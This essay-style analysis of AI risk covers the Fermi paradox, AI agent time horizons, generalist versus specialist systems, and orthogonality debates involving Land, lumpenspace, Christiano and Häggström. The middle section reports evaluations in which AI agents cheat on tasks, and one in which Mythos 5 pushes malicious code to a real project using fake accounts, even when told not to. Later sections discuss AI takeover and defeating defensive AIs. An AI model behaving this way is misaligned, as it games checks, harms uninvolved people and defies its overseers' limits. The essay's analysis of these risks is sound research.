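R\* is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of suitable planets for each of those stars. Their product is about 0.1 per year. The next three terms are the fractions of suitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then advanced technology. Garrett uses an optimistic value of 0.1 for their product. L is the number of years a civilization keeps transmitting. The number of civilizations transmitting now, N, is therefore about 0.01 × L. If AI ends civilizations after 100 to 200 years, N is only one or two, and we would probably miss them.

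But an AI that destroyed its makers could become far more conspicuous than they were. If it spread, it would either be visible from far away or have reached us already. Garrett writes that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He also finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would depend on its biological makers to survive, though he gives no argument for this. Both remarks weaken his explanation, which works only if the AIs also die out, or stay near home and remain undetectable.

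This condition is strict, even by his own figures. A rate of 0.01 per year means that a new civilization appears in the Galaxy every century, or ten million in the past billion years. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, probes could cross the Galaxy in about a million years. If each civilization had just a three-in-ten-million chance of producing an AI that spread, the chance of finding the Galaxy empty would be only about 5%.

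So either almost every AI fails to spread or there have been very few AIs. The second is easier to believe. Garrett notes that biologists put the product of the three life terms many orders of magnitude below his optimistic value. If that product is one in a billion, a civilization appears in the Galaxy about once every ten billion years, and there may never have been another AI here.

There are other reasons not to conclude much from the silence. People could have evolved only on a planet that nobody had already taken, so finding our own surroundings untouched is weaker evidence than it seems. This problem doesn't apply to distant galaxies, but we would have little warning of an AI expanding at close to the speed of light. The silence is also equally strong evidence against expansion by friendly AIs and by living aliens, so it isn't specific evidence about misaligned ones. It does rule out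 a universe in which AIs are common, usually survive their makers, and spread slowly and visibly.

Garrett recommends settling other planets, partly so that some people would survive an AI disaster on Earth and could learn from it. This would protect them from an AI that could not leave Earth, but one that could launch probes to other galaxies could easily reach Mars.

### How long AI systems can work alone

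The best-known measure of how well AIs work independently is the time horizon devised by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The confidence interval is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

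Research inside AI companies is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on its staff's use of AI agents, estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

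The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's tests imply tasks more than 30 times as long.

The agents are more reliable than these short times suggest. If each 16 minutes of work had an independent 80% chance of success, a six-hour task would succeed less than 1% of the time, but OpenAI's agents complete about a third of such tasks. Some long tasks may be easy, but the agents probably also catch many of their own mistakes, a skill that would matter most to an AI with nobody left to help it.

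AIs do all of this work on computers that people power, build and repair. If an AI with late-2026 abilities killed everyone, it would very probably stop running when the power grid failed. However, AIs' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so weak planning may not remain the main obstacle for long, though robots and chip factories take longer to build than software.

### Do weaker models misbehave more?

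If weaker models are more likely to turn against people, an AI that destroys humanity is more likely to be unable to survive or spread. Recent tests give mixed evidence on whether weaker models misbehave more.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, for example by passing a check without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* were 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

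Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so these results fit the idea that weaker models behave worse. But three other OpenAI models came between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which suggests that behavior depends on a company's training methods as well as a model's ability. Cheating on a test is also very different from attacking people.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied behaviour closer to an attack. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

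Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with ability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports a similar contrast from Anthropic's replays of the incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time and three other models attacked between 0% and 13% of the time.

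The older models' low rates are partly due to a lack of skill. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble carrying out the attack, rather than harm or the limits of the task. They might have gone ahead if they had been more skilled.

The newer Claude models more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89%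 of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

So greater ability can make a model more dangerous until its developers correct the fault, and these tests give no good reason to expect that an AI that turns on people will be weak. AISI warned that even a constant rate of misbehavior could do more damage as models improve, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

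Mythos 5's behavior shows that a capable model can pursue a task with little regard for the consequences. The AISI researchers replayed the incident, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although it usually said that an attack would harm someone when they asked it directly. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers think it was probably trying to finish its assigned task rather than pursuing a larger aim of its own.

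## Do more general systems beat more specialized ones?

The objection assumes that broad ability beats narrow ability. Biologists have tested a similar idea in animals, using brain size relative to body size to estimate how flexibly a species behaves. The estimate is rough because a bigger brain may also bring sharper senses or better control of movement.

### Big brains in new places

When people release a species on another continent, it has to cope with unfamiliar food, predators and diseases, so flexible behavior ought to help. The ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues examined 645 introductions of 195 bird species. Birds with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish lasting populations, even after allowing for how much effort went into introducing them.

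Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles, using 561 introductions of 72 species. Larger brains were associated with success in six of seven regions, but the result was statistically clear in only three, and the size of the effect varied a great deal. If their figures use natural logarithms, a brain 20% heavier than expected raised the odds of success by about 5% in the region that includes Europe and northern Asia, and by about 70% in Central and South America. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food may be too scarce there to support an organ that uses so much energy.

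Other studies found no advantage. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* examined which parrots had established breeding populations in the United States and found no detectable effect of brain size (p = 0.341). The only factor with a detectable effect was how long ago the species had first arrived. Parrots all have fairly large brains, so an effect of brain size would be hard to detect among them, but the result suggests that a head start can matter more than a modest difference in intelligence.

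*Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* finds that birds that reached remote islands by themselves did not come from especially large-brained lineages either. They evolved larger brains after they arrived. In Sol's data, people had transported the birds. Intelligence may therefore help a species more with settling in a new place than with getting there.

### What a brain costs

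The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Breeding experiments show that other animals also give something up for better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defend their conclusion, which other biologists had challenged, that female guppies bred for large brains outperformed small-brained ones in a learning task. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports a later experiment in which brain size affected survival among predators only in females.

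The large-brained guppies also tended to have fewer offspring, according to a review of such drawbacks in *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants. Fruit flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. In the study itself, the pheasants that were slow to unlearn an old association survived longer in the wild.

Most living things have no brain. Plants contain about 80% of the carbon in living matter, and animals contain less than 1%. But humans and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one. Humans, the most general species on Earth, have displaced most of the large animals that competed with them for land, but have never come close to displacing bacteria. A superior AI might likewise leave simpler systems alone wherever removing them would use more resources than it gained.

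### Stable and changing environments

Ecologists distinguish generalists, which can live in many conditions, from specialists, which do very well in a few. Which wins depends largely on how much conditions change.

Suppose a specialist population doubles in every good year and shrinks to 30% of its size in every bad one, while a generalist population grows by 20% every year. After ten good years, the specialist has grown about a thousandfold and the generalist only sixfold. If good and bad years alternate, the specialist shrinks by 40% every two years, because 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, while the generalist grows by 44%. Growth compounds, so one very bad year can cancel several good ones. With these invented figures, the specialist outgrows the generalist in the long run only if more than about 73% of years are good.

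Real birds partly fit this picture. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared more than 1,200 species and found larger brains in those whose surroundings vary more. But *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that small-brained grouse live all year in some of the same harsh places. They can eat buds and conifer needles, which remain available all winter, so much of the variation hardly affects them.

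Learning helps only when change is fairly predictable, because an animal gains nothing from remembering past conditions if they are unrelated to future ones. *Nematode mind*, a review of learning in worms, notes that evolution favors learning when conditions vary within a single lifetime but follow some pattern.

A learner can arrive with few useful skills and then become a specialist in whatever it finds, unlike an animal born moderately good at everything. General capability in an AI is closer to this ability to learn than to moderate skill at everything.

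### General and specialized AI

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. It appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method can therefore do better on some problems only by doing worse on others.

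The theorem is less relevant to real-world competition than it seems, because it averages over an enormous number of problems in which past data are useless for predicting the future. Real problems share the same physics and mathematics, so a single method can do well on nearly all of them and lose only on problems that nobody encounters.

Their argument from limited resources is stronger. A network that learns two tasks may do worse at both because the tasks compete for the same capacity, a problem engineers call negative transfer. One remedy is to divide a large model into parts and send each input only to the parts that suit it. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as specialization inside a system that merely looks general. That's fair, but it also means a general system can have many of the benefits of specialization.

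Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins and which greatly improved on earlier methods. More recently, DeepMind's specialized hurricane model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in 2025, its first season. But its competitors were human forecasters and other weather models, not general AIs. Hurricanes also suit a specialized model well, because they follow the same physics every year and there are decades of records.

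General models have overtaken specialized ones in other fields. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini reached the gold standard working from the problems as written, although it had some extra training in mathematics.

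*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar reversal. OpenAI tuned its model o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and gave it strategies that people had designed for the contest. It scored 213 points out of 600. OpenAI's later model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems without such strategies, enough for a gold medal.

The general models in these comparisons were also newer, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of generality. A version of o3 tuned for the contest might have scored higher still. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. They add that a system still gains from concentrating on one field. The cases suggest that a specialist usually wins at its own task when resources are equal, but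 that general models often catch up because companies invest much more in them.

A general system also doesn't have to beat a specialist if it can use one. Language models play chess far worse than Stockfish, the leading chess program, but an AI agent that can run software can run Stockfish. Stockfish can't call on a language model when the problem isn't chess. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend a system that quickly learns whatever skill it needs, and they propose to measure it by how fast it learns. They reject the word "general" for such a system, but it would have the advantage that the objection describes in a contest for the lightcone.

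### Drexler's services

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so he expects better and better gadgets instead of one superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes in more detail a large collection of AI services, each of which completes a limited task within a budget and a deadline. One service might design a part, and another might test it.

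Some of these services develop new ones. When a customer brings an unfamiliar task, these services gather data, train a system to do it and check the result. The collection can therefore learn to do anything a single superintelligence could, and can speed up its own improvement, without any part of it having long-term goals in the world. A misaligned AI that tried to take over would face the whole collection, including services built for surveillance and defense.

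The usual reply is that single agents would outcompete such a collection. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) made a version of this argument earlier. An AI that chooses its own actions can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, so it should learn faster and be worth more to its owner than one that only answers questions. This gives companies a reason to turn their tools into agents.

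Some tasks are also hard to divide among specialized systems. A company's plans for products, hiring and finance affect one another and change every month. A system that handles all of them may do better than a set of services that each handle one part, especially if people have to combine the services' work.

AI development since 2019 has partly supported both views. Companies sell general models that work as agents for hours, though Drexler's account implied that such agents would be unnecessary. But those agents also hand work to subagents and specialized tools, much as the AI services he described would, and this arrangement of a general system directing specialized ones has prevailed so far.

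### Could a narrow AI defeat a general one?

In a post quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser 2016), LeCun proposed protecting people from a malevolent general AI with a narrow AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. He argued that the narrow AI would win if both had the same computing resources, because it could devote all of them to the fight while the general AI was also taking over the world. LeCun labeled the post as not really serious, and Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, ignored that part of it. But in a public debate in 2019, LeCun made the same claim without the label, on the grounds that specialized machines always beat general ones.

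A contest between programs that play the board game Go gives the claim some support. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games by steering them into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. It otherwise plays poorly, and human amateurs can beat it.

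KataGo was an easy target partly because its attackers could practice against a fixed copy that did not learn from its defeats, and the rules of Go never changed. A general AI that was losing a conflict could look for the cause and try something else. It could also attack in ways the defender had never practiced against, such as releasing a pathogen, bribing an official or spreading a false financial rumor. To handle all of these, a defender would need to be nearly as general as its opponent.

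Equal resources are also a large assumption. An AI trying to take over would seek more computers, and it might not reveal itself until it had them. In the 2019 debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell found the idea of armed defensive machines alarming. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, understood Russell to be worried that these machines could also turn out misaligned, and would already have weapons.

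LeCun's idea is more plausible for limited jobs, such as detecting one kind of intrusion or guarding one laboratory. He also pointed out that a virus can kill a person even though it has no intelligence. But people eradicated smallpox with a vaccine, and the virus could adapt only by mutating.

### The cost of unneeded intelligence

Some critics of the idea that intelligence always wins point out that all thinking uses energy and time. More thinking helps an agent only while it brings in more resources than it uses. Beyond that point, a simpler rival has more left over for growth, and selection should remove the extra intelligence.

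*What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs. But when the breeders stopped selecting for fast learning, the wasps gradually returned to the ordinary level, which suggests that the ability had a small cost that nobody could measure directly. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals are only moderate learners: better learning may have costs of this kind, selection may not favor it, or there may be too little useful genetic variation for selection to act on.

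In space, the argument for specialized systems becomes stronger once science has nothing useful left to discover. So far, greater intelligence has repeatedly brought in more energy than it used by opening up new sources, from cooked food to nuclear power. But if a civilization already has the best possible solar collectors and rockets, more thought cannot improve them. The most competitive system might then be a simple machine that copies itself as quickly as possible.

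An AI can avoid much of the burden that intelligence places on animals. An animal has to feed its brain all the time, but an AI can store a program and run it only when needed. A probe that coasts for a billion years needs almost no computation on the way, so the main burden of its intelligence is the weight of the computer and memory it carries, plus the fuel to slow them down. A general AI could also send out simple probes where they work best, an option that a narrow AI might be unable to discover.

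That would not help if a simple probe met something its makers had not foreseen, because advice from home could take millions of years to arrive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, about systems that grow and consume resources for their own sake. A listener asked whether such systems would have to be intelligent. Carlsmith replied that they might not, and that "gray goo", a mass of mindless self-copying machines, is possible. But he thought they would plausibly need intelligence eventually if they had to fight clever opponents and solve new problems.

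### When competition goes in circles

In the same discussion, Carlsmith doubted that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. Wins can also form a loop. The attacking Go program beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, who beat the attacking program.

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2002) grew three strains of *E. coli* together. One strain makes a poison, another is sensitive to it, and the third is resistant. The poison-making strain kills the sensitive one. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the poison-making one, which is slowed by both making the poison and resisting it. Only the resistant strain survived in a shaken flask, where every strain met every other, but all three lasted on a flat surface, where the bacteria met only their neighbors.

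The bacteria are evidence against the idea that the best competitor must eventually own everything. Territories in space would be more like the surface than the flask, because distant systems could not reach one another quickly. A weaker AI might keep its galaxies for a very long time if the rival that could beat it had already lost to something else.

Generality can break such loops, though. A player who sees the opponent's hand before choosing between rock, paper and scissors never has to lose. An unarmed human loses to both the shark and the gorilla, but humans can build boats, cages and guns to defeat either. This works only if the general system learns what it is facing in time to respond, which it might not if the attack arrives at nearly the speed of light.

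### When generality pays

Generality matters most in unfamiliar conditions. Self-copying probes would land on billions of different asteroids and planets, and a method that worked on Mercury might fail on some of them. An AI that could only follow a fixed method would be unable to take those places, though it might still take most of a galaxy if its method suited the most common kinds of rock.

An intelligent opponent makes almost any environment unfamiliar by looking for situations the other side cannot handle. A narrow AI might spread easily through an empty universe and then lose quickly to a rival that studied it. But a narrow attacker can also beat a more general defender that cannot change, as KataGo's defeats show.

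Long time horizons also favor more general systems, because they leave time to learn new skills and to make up for the time spent learning them. An AI without rivals could spend a million years on research and lose almost none of the galaxies within its reach, while one racing another AI to the same asteroids might lose everything by stopping to think for a month. The more general system is therefore weakest early on, when the work is familiar and a few weeks can decide who gets the factories.

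Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing broad systems with narrow ones. We can infer little from it about a contest between two AIs that can both learn any skill they need, because the outcome may depend on speed, resources or which started first.

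## Does a pointless goal make an AI less competitive?

Suppose two AIs start at the same time with the same skills and computers. One's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the other's is to become as intelligent as possible. Some writers expect the second to win because of its goal alone. If they are right, even a squiggle maximizer with no gaps in its abilities would eventually lose.

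Their argument has three premises:

1. Greater intelligence helps an AI reach almost any goal.
2. An AI that wants intelligence only as a means pays a cost that an AI devoted to intelligence avoids.
3. The two compete for long enough, and on equal enough terms, for that cost to decide the outcome.

The first premise is part of instrumental convergence, and people who worry about paperclip maximizers accept it. Whether the third is true depends on head starts and on whether an early winner can shut out later rivals. Most of the dispute about goals is about the second premise.

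### Nick Land's argument

The British philosopher Nick Land made the argument in a series of posts on his blog, Xenosystems. In "Against Orthogonality", Land claims that the means on Bostrom's list, such as survival, resources and greater intelligence, are the only real final goals. He argues that everything else that looks like a final goal began as a means and grew until somebody wanted it for its own sake.

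Some people pile up wealth for its own sake. According to *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog essay that discusses Land, a believer in orthogonality sees this as a reversal of means and ends, and asks what the wealth is ultimately for. Land thinks nature produces all its goals by this kind of reversal, so the question has no further answer.

"Stupid Monsters" applies this view to the paperclip maximizer. An AI can become superintelligent only by working on its own thinking, and Land expects it to examine its goal along the way. He points out that evolution failed to keep humans devoted to spreading their genes.

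Land makes his best argument in "Will-to-Think", which adapts an older thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he foresees that he would then kill people. The original shows why an AI would protect its goal. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land argues that anyone who refuses this pill trusts something more than intelligence, and will lose to those who take it.

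But Gandhi could also take a small dose, look for a pill with milder side effects, or first study how such pills change people. Each of these takes time, and a less cautious rival might use that time to get ahead. So Land's argument shows that caution about one's goal can be a competitive disadvantage, but it doesn't show how large that disadvantage is.

### The cost of keeping a goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous lumpenspace, develops Land's view into a more specific claim about the work and risk involved in keeping a goal. An AI defines its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and that picture changes as it learns. An AI might start out thinking of paperclips as bent pieces of steel wire that hold sheets of paper together. Once it learns to build things atom by atom, it has to decide whether a loop a few hundred atoms long is a paperclip,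 and whether anything is a paperclip when there is no paper left to hold. It has to translate its goal again after every such change, and a bad translation could lead it to use up a galaxy making the wrong thing.

lumpenspace describes two further burdens. The AI has to go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of training. It also has to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but weaken its attachment to paperclips. Rivals that aim directly at greater ability avoid these burdens, so they should win a long competition.

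This conclusion is not very reassuring, because a crude AI could still wreck the world before it loses, and the winners might not be kind. In the comments, lumpenspace agreed that peaceful coexistence is unlikely.

Knowing that its goal is an accident may not burden an AI at all. A commenter pointed out that people know their values are accidents of evolution and still care about them. An AI could likewise understand exactly where its goal came from and keep it.

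Human history is lumpenspace's main evidence that goals change as intelligence grows. A drive for status that evolved in small bands of primates has led to rockets and abstract mathematics. But the essay also mentions birth control and monasteries, which count against the claim about competition. Monks have reflected on their goals more than most people, and they leave no descendants. So reflection may well change goals, but it doesn't reliably make them more competitive.

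Translation also seems to require few resources. DNA can store roughly 200 million gigabytes per gram. At that density, a trillion-byte definition of "paperclip" would weigh about five millionths of a gram, or one six-millionth of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. Every copy of the AI could use the same translation. The AI could also postpone deciding the hard cases until it had finished expanding, because more matter and energy would be useful whatever turned out to count as a paperclip.

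An AI devoted to intelligence would also have to work out what its goal means in practice. As one critic of the essay noted, there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endlessly many directions to develop mathematics in. The AI would have to decide how much weight to give speed, memory and breadth, and it might use a galaxy's resources to prove theorems that never helped it compete.

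Such an AI might not even fight. If it valued intelligence wherever it occurred, it would have a reason to give its resources to a cleverer rival, even one that wanted paperclips. A system that wanted its own growth would not have this weakness. So if competition favors any goal, it is more likely to favor expansion (as in what Carlsmith calls locust-like values) than thought for its own sake.

A commenter on the April essay made a related point about ants, which are very successful without being clever. Small software agents that copied themselves easily and adopted one another's useful tricks might beat a very intelligent agent by being fast, numerous and varied. lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for the lightcone, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That is true of ants, which evolve slowly, but the argument is less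 convincing for software, which could change within minutes.

The burden of turning down upgrades is harder to dismiss. A paperclip maximizer has to check that each new version of itself will still want paperclips. If the checks are slow, or the best designs fail them, it falls behind a rival that installs whatever works best. But an AI that wants power for itself also has to check its upgrades, because a new version might use that power for something else. Only an AI that doesn't care what replaces it can skip the checks entirely.

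A simple goal might even make the checks easier. An engineer who read a draft of the essay argued that a rich goal may contain hidden contradictions, while a narrow one could be written as a formal specification and built into a chip. If so, an AI could need fewer resources to preserve a paperclip goal than to preserve human values, and the selection argument would be stronger against a friendly AI than against a paperclip maximizer.

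### Copying a rival's strategy

A patient paperclip maximizer would delay making paperclips, because it could make far more later if it first used its steel to build factories. In the meantime it would do research, build weapons and launch probes, just as an AI that wanted power for its own sake would, so an observer might be unable to tell the two apart for billions of years.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) discusses a general version of this idea. The name comes from a proof in game theory. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow the same method, as if moving second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the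 second player has no such method.

The proof works because both players want the same kind of thing and can make the same moves. It fails in chess, where a player sometimes has to make a move that weakens their position.

Christiano applies the idea to people who share the world with misaligned AIs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much influence, and decide later what to do with it. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 groups with 1% each and every group copies the AI's methods, each group should expect to do as well as the AI, so people together should keep about 99% of the influence.

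By the same strategy-stealing argument, a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be at a disadvantage against a rival that wanted power. If ten equally strong AIs compete and one of them wants paperclips, it should expect to end up with about a tenth of the total.

Christiano does not think the assumption is always true, and much of his post is about how it could fail. He is mainly concerned with how it could fail for people. Several of these failures would be much less of a problem for a paperclip maximizer, as the last column of the table suggests.

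| Possible failure | Why it would hurt people | Would it hurt a paperclip maximizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | People can't gain influence by building smarter AIs if those AIs want something else | Yes, if its own upgrades stop wanting paperclips |
| Values drift | Later generations may want different things | Yes, if its copies drift too |
| People are fragile | An enemy could threaten them with a plague | No, once it can run its own industry |
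| Persuasion | Clever arguments could change what people want | Probably less, if its goal is stable |
| Recklessness | People may refuse gambles that an AI would take | Only if its rival is more reckless |
| Disunity | People may find it harder to act together than AIs do | Probably not, if its copies share its goal |

Christiano considers the difficulty of alignment the most important of these. If every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, he points out, building a smart AI would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Land in effect describes the same failure, with intelligence in place of paperclips. If every sufficiently capable AI came to want intelligence above all, a paperclip maximizer could not become much more capable without ceasing to be one. Land and his critics therefore disagree about the factual question of whether an AI can improve itself greatly and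 keep its goal.

In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised another difficulty. An AI that respects its users' wishes may also have to respect their mistakes, and people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. This could seriously handicap people and their AIs, but not a misaligned AI that had stopped taking instructions.

Impatience is a more serious weakness. An AI that wanted paperclips soon would spend resources on them while its rivals invested. Christiano treats caring less about the long term as a one-time loss of influence that does not otherwise change the competition. That is right if the AI spends part of its resources once and invests the rest, but if it spends part of its income every year, it keeps growing more slowly than its rivals.

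Even a patient paperclip maximizer has to make paperclips eventually. If a dangerous rival could always appear, starting would never be completely safe. The AI could keep arming itself forever and make hardly any paperclips, or it could make them and become weaker. Its goal would therefore put it at a disadvantage, but mostly after it had taken all the territory it could reach.

### Could anyone build such an AI?

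Land doubts that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible at all. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis with two exceptions: goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. His examples of the second are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. These are extreme cases of the disadvantage that lumpenspace describes. Armstrong therefore accepts that a goal can make an agent less effective, though a paperclip goal is far simpler than his examples.

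According to Armstrong, anyone who rejects his claim must believe that there is some goal for which no efficient AI can exist. Even a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to build one, as would a human society with a million years and a strong motive. A rich and highly motivated society also couldn't achieve the goal by its own efforts. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about people. Yudkowsky's example of an alien who pays for paperclips shows why, because people who took the offer wouldn't become worse at science or war.

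This answers "Stupid Monsters" well, but it doesn't answer the selection argument. Armstrong says explicitly that he is discussing which agents can exist, not how intelligence and goals affect each other over time. lumpenspace's claim is about which of those agents would end up in charge after competing.

Much of the debate under the essay concerned whether this contradicts orthogonality. One critic replied that orthogonality never implied that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition, which would be obviously false. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people slide from claiming that a hostile AI is possible to claiming that one is likely. In a small poll quoted in the same debate, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The critic is right about what the thesis states, but lumpenspace seems right that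 many people read more into it.

John David Pressman, a writer on AI, allows that an AI which improved itself might do best to value intelligence for its own sake. But he says a company could combine a strong predictor and a strong planner with a great deal of hardware, and give the result a worthless goal. It wouldn't matter that such a mind could never have developed on its own, because engineers would have built it.

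Dog breeding shows that people can produce things that natural selection would not. French bulldogs are very popular, but most are born by caesarean section, and the breed would probably disappear quickly without vets and owners. An AI built by a company could be in the same position once it had killed the engineers, unless the hardware it took over made up for its weakness. Pressman's point therefore explains how a poor competitor could take over the Earth, but not how it could keep the rest of the reachable universe against a stronger rival.

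Pressman doubts that the first very capable AIs will be paperclip maximizers. One of his reasons is that different models, trained on data about the same world, tend to learn similar concepts, though he adds that their goals could still differ. Similar concepts would also make it easier for an AI to carry its goal over from one version to the next, which is a reason to doubt that translating the goal would take much effort.

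### Would a general intelligence reject its goal?

An AI might also give up a pointless goal even without competition. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that an AI general enough to escape human control might not keep a foolish goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated champion Go players, whose only goal is to win at Go. According to the usual case for AI risk, it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and realize that it can't win if someone turns it off. Both thoughts require it to reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can do this would never conclude that stabbing its opponent would be wrong, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

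They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who decides which battles are worth fighting. They think a serious threat to humanity would need the general's kind of intelligence. But a general who abandons a battle usually does so because she still wants to win the war, so the example doesn't show that she would question the war itself.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent AI could have all of these thoughts and still keep its goal. The AI needs a standard to decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard making paperclips is nearly always the better goal.

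Häggström also distinguishes considering an idea from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, although it can easily consider the possibility. The AI can likewise consider the claim that sparing people is better. It can correctly reject the claim if "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", or accept it without caring if "better" refers to human suffering.

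Mythos 5 behaved somewhat like this when it attacked despite recognizing the harm, but that is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might reflect much more before acting.

Häggström's reply depends on the AI having a final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more and switch to protecting them. Häggström answered that an AI which did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal, though he admits that this answer is somewhat circular. It may be right by definition, but it doesn't tell us whether training produces AIs with final goals in this strict sense. lumpenspace doubts that it does, because real neural networks are messy and have no separate, protected place for a goal.

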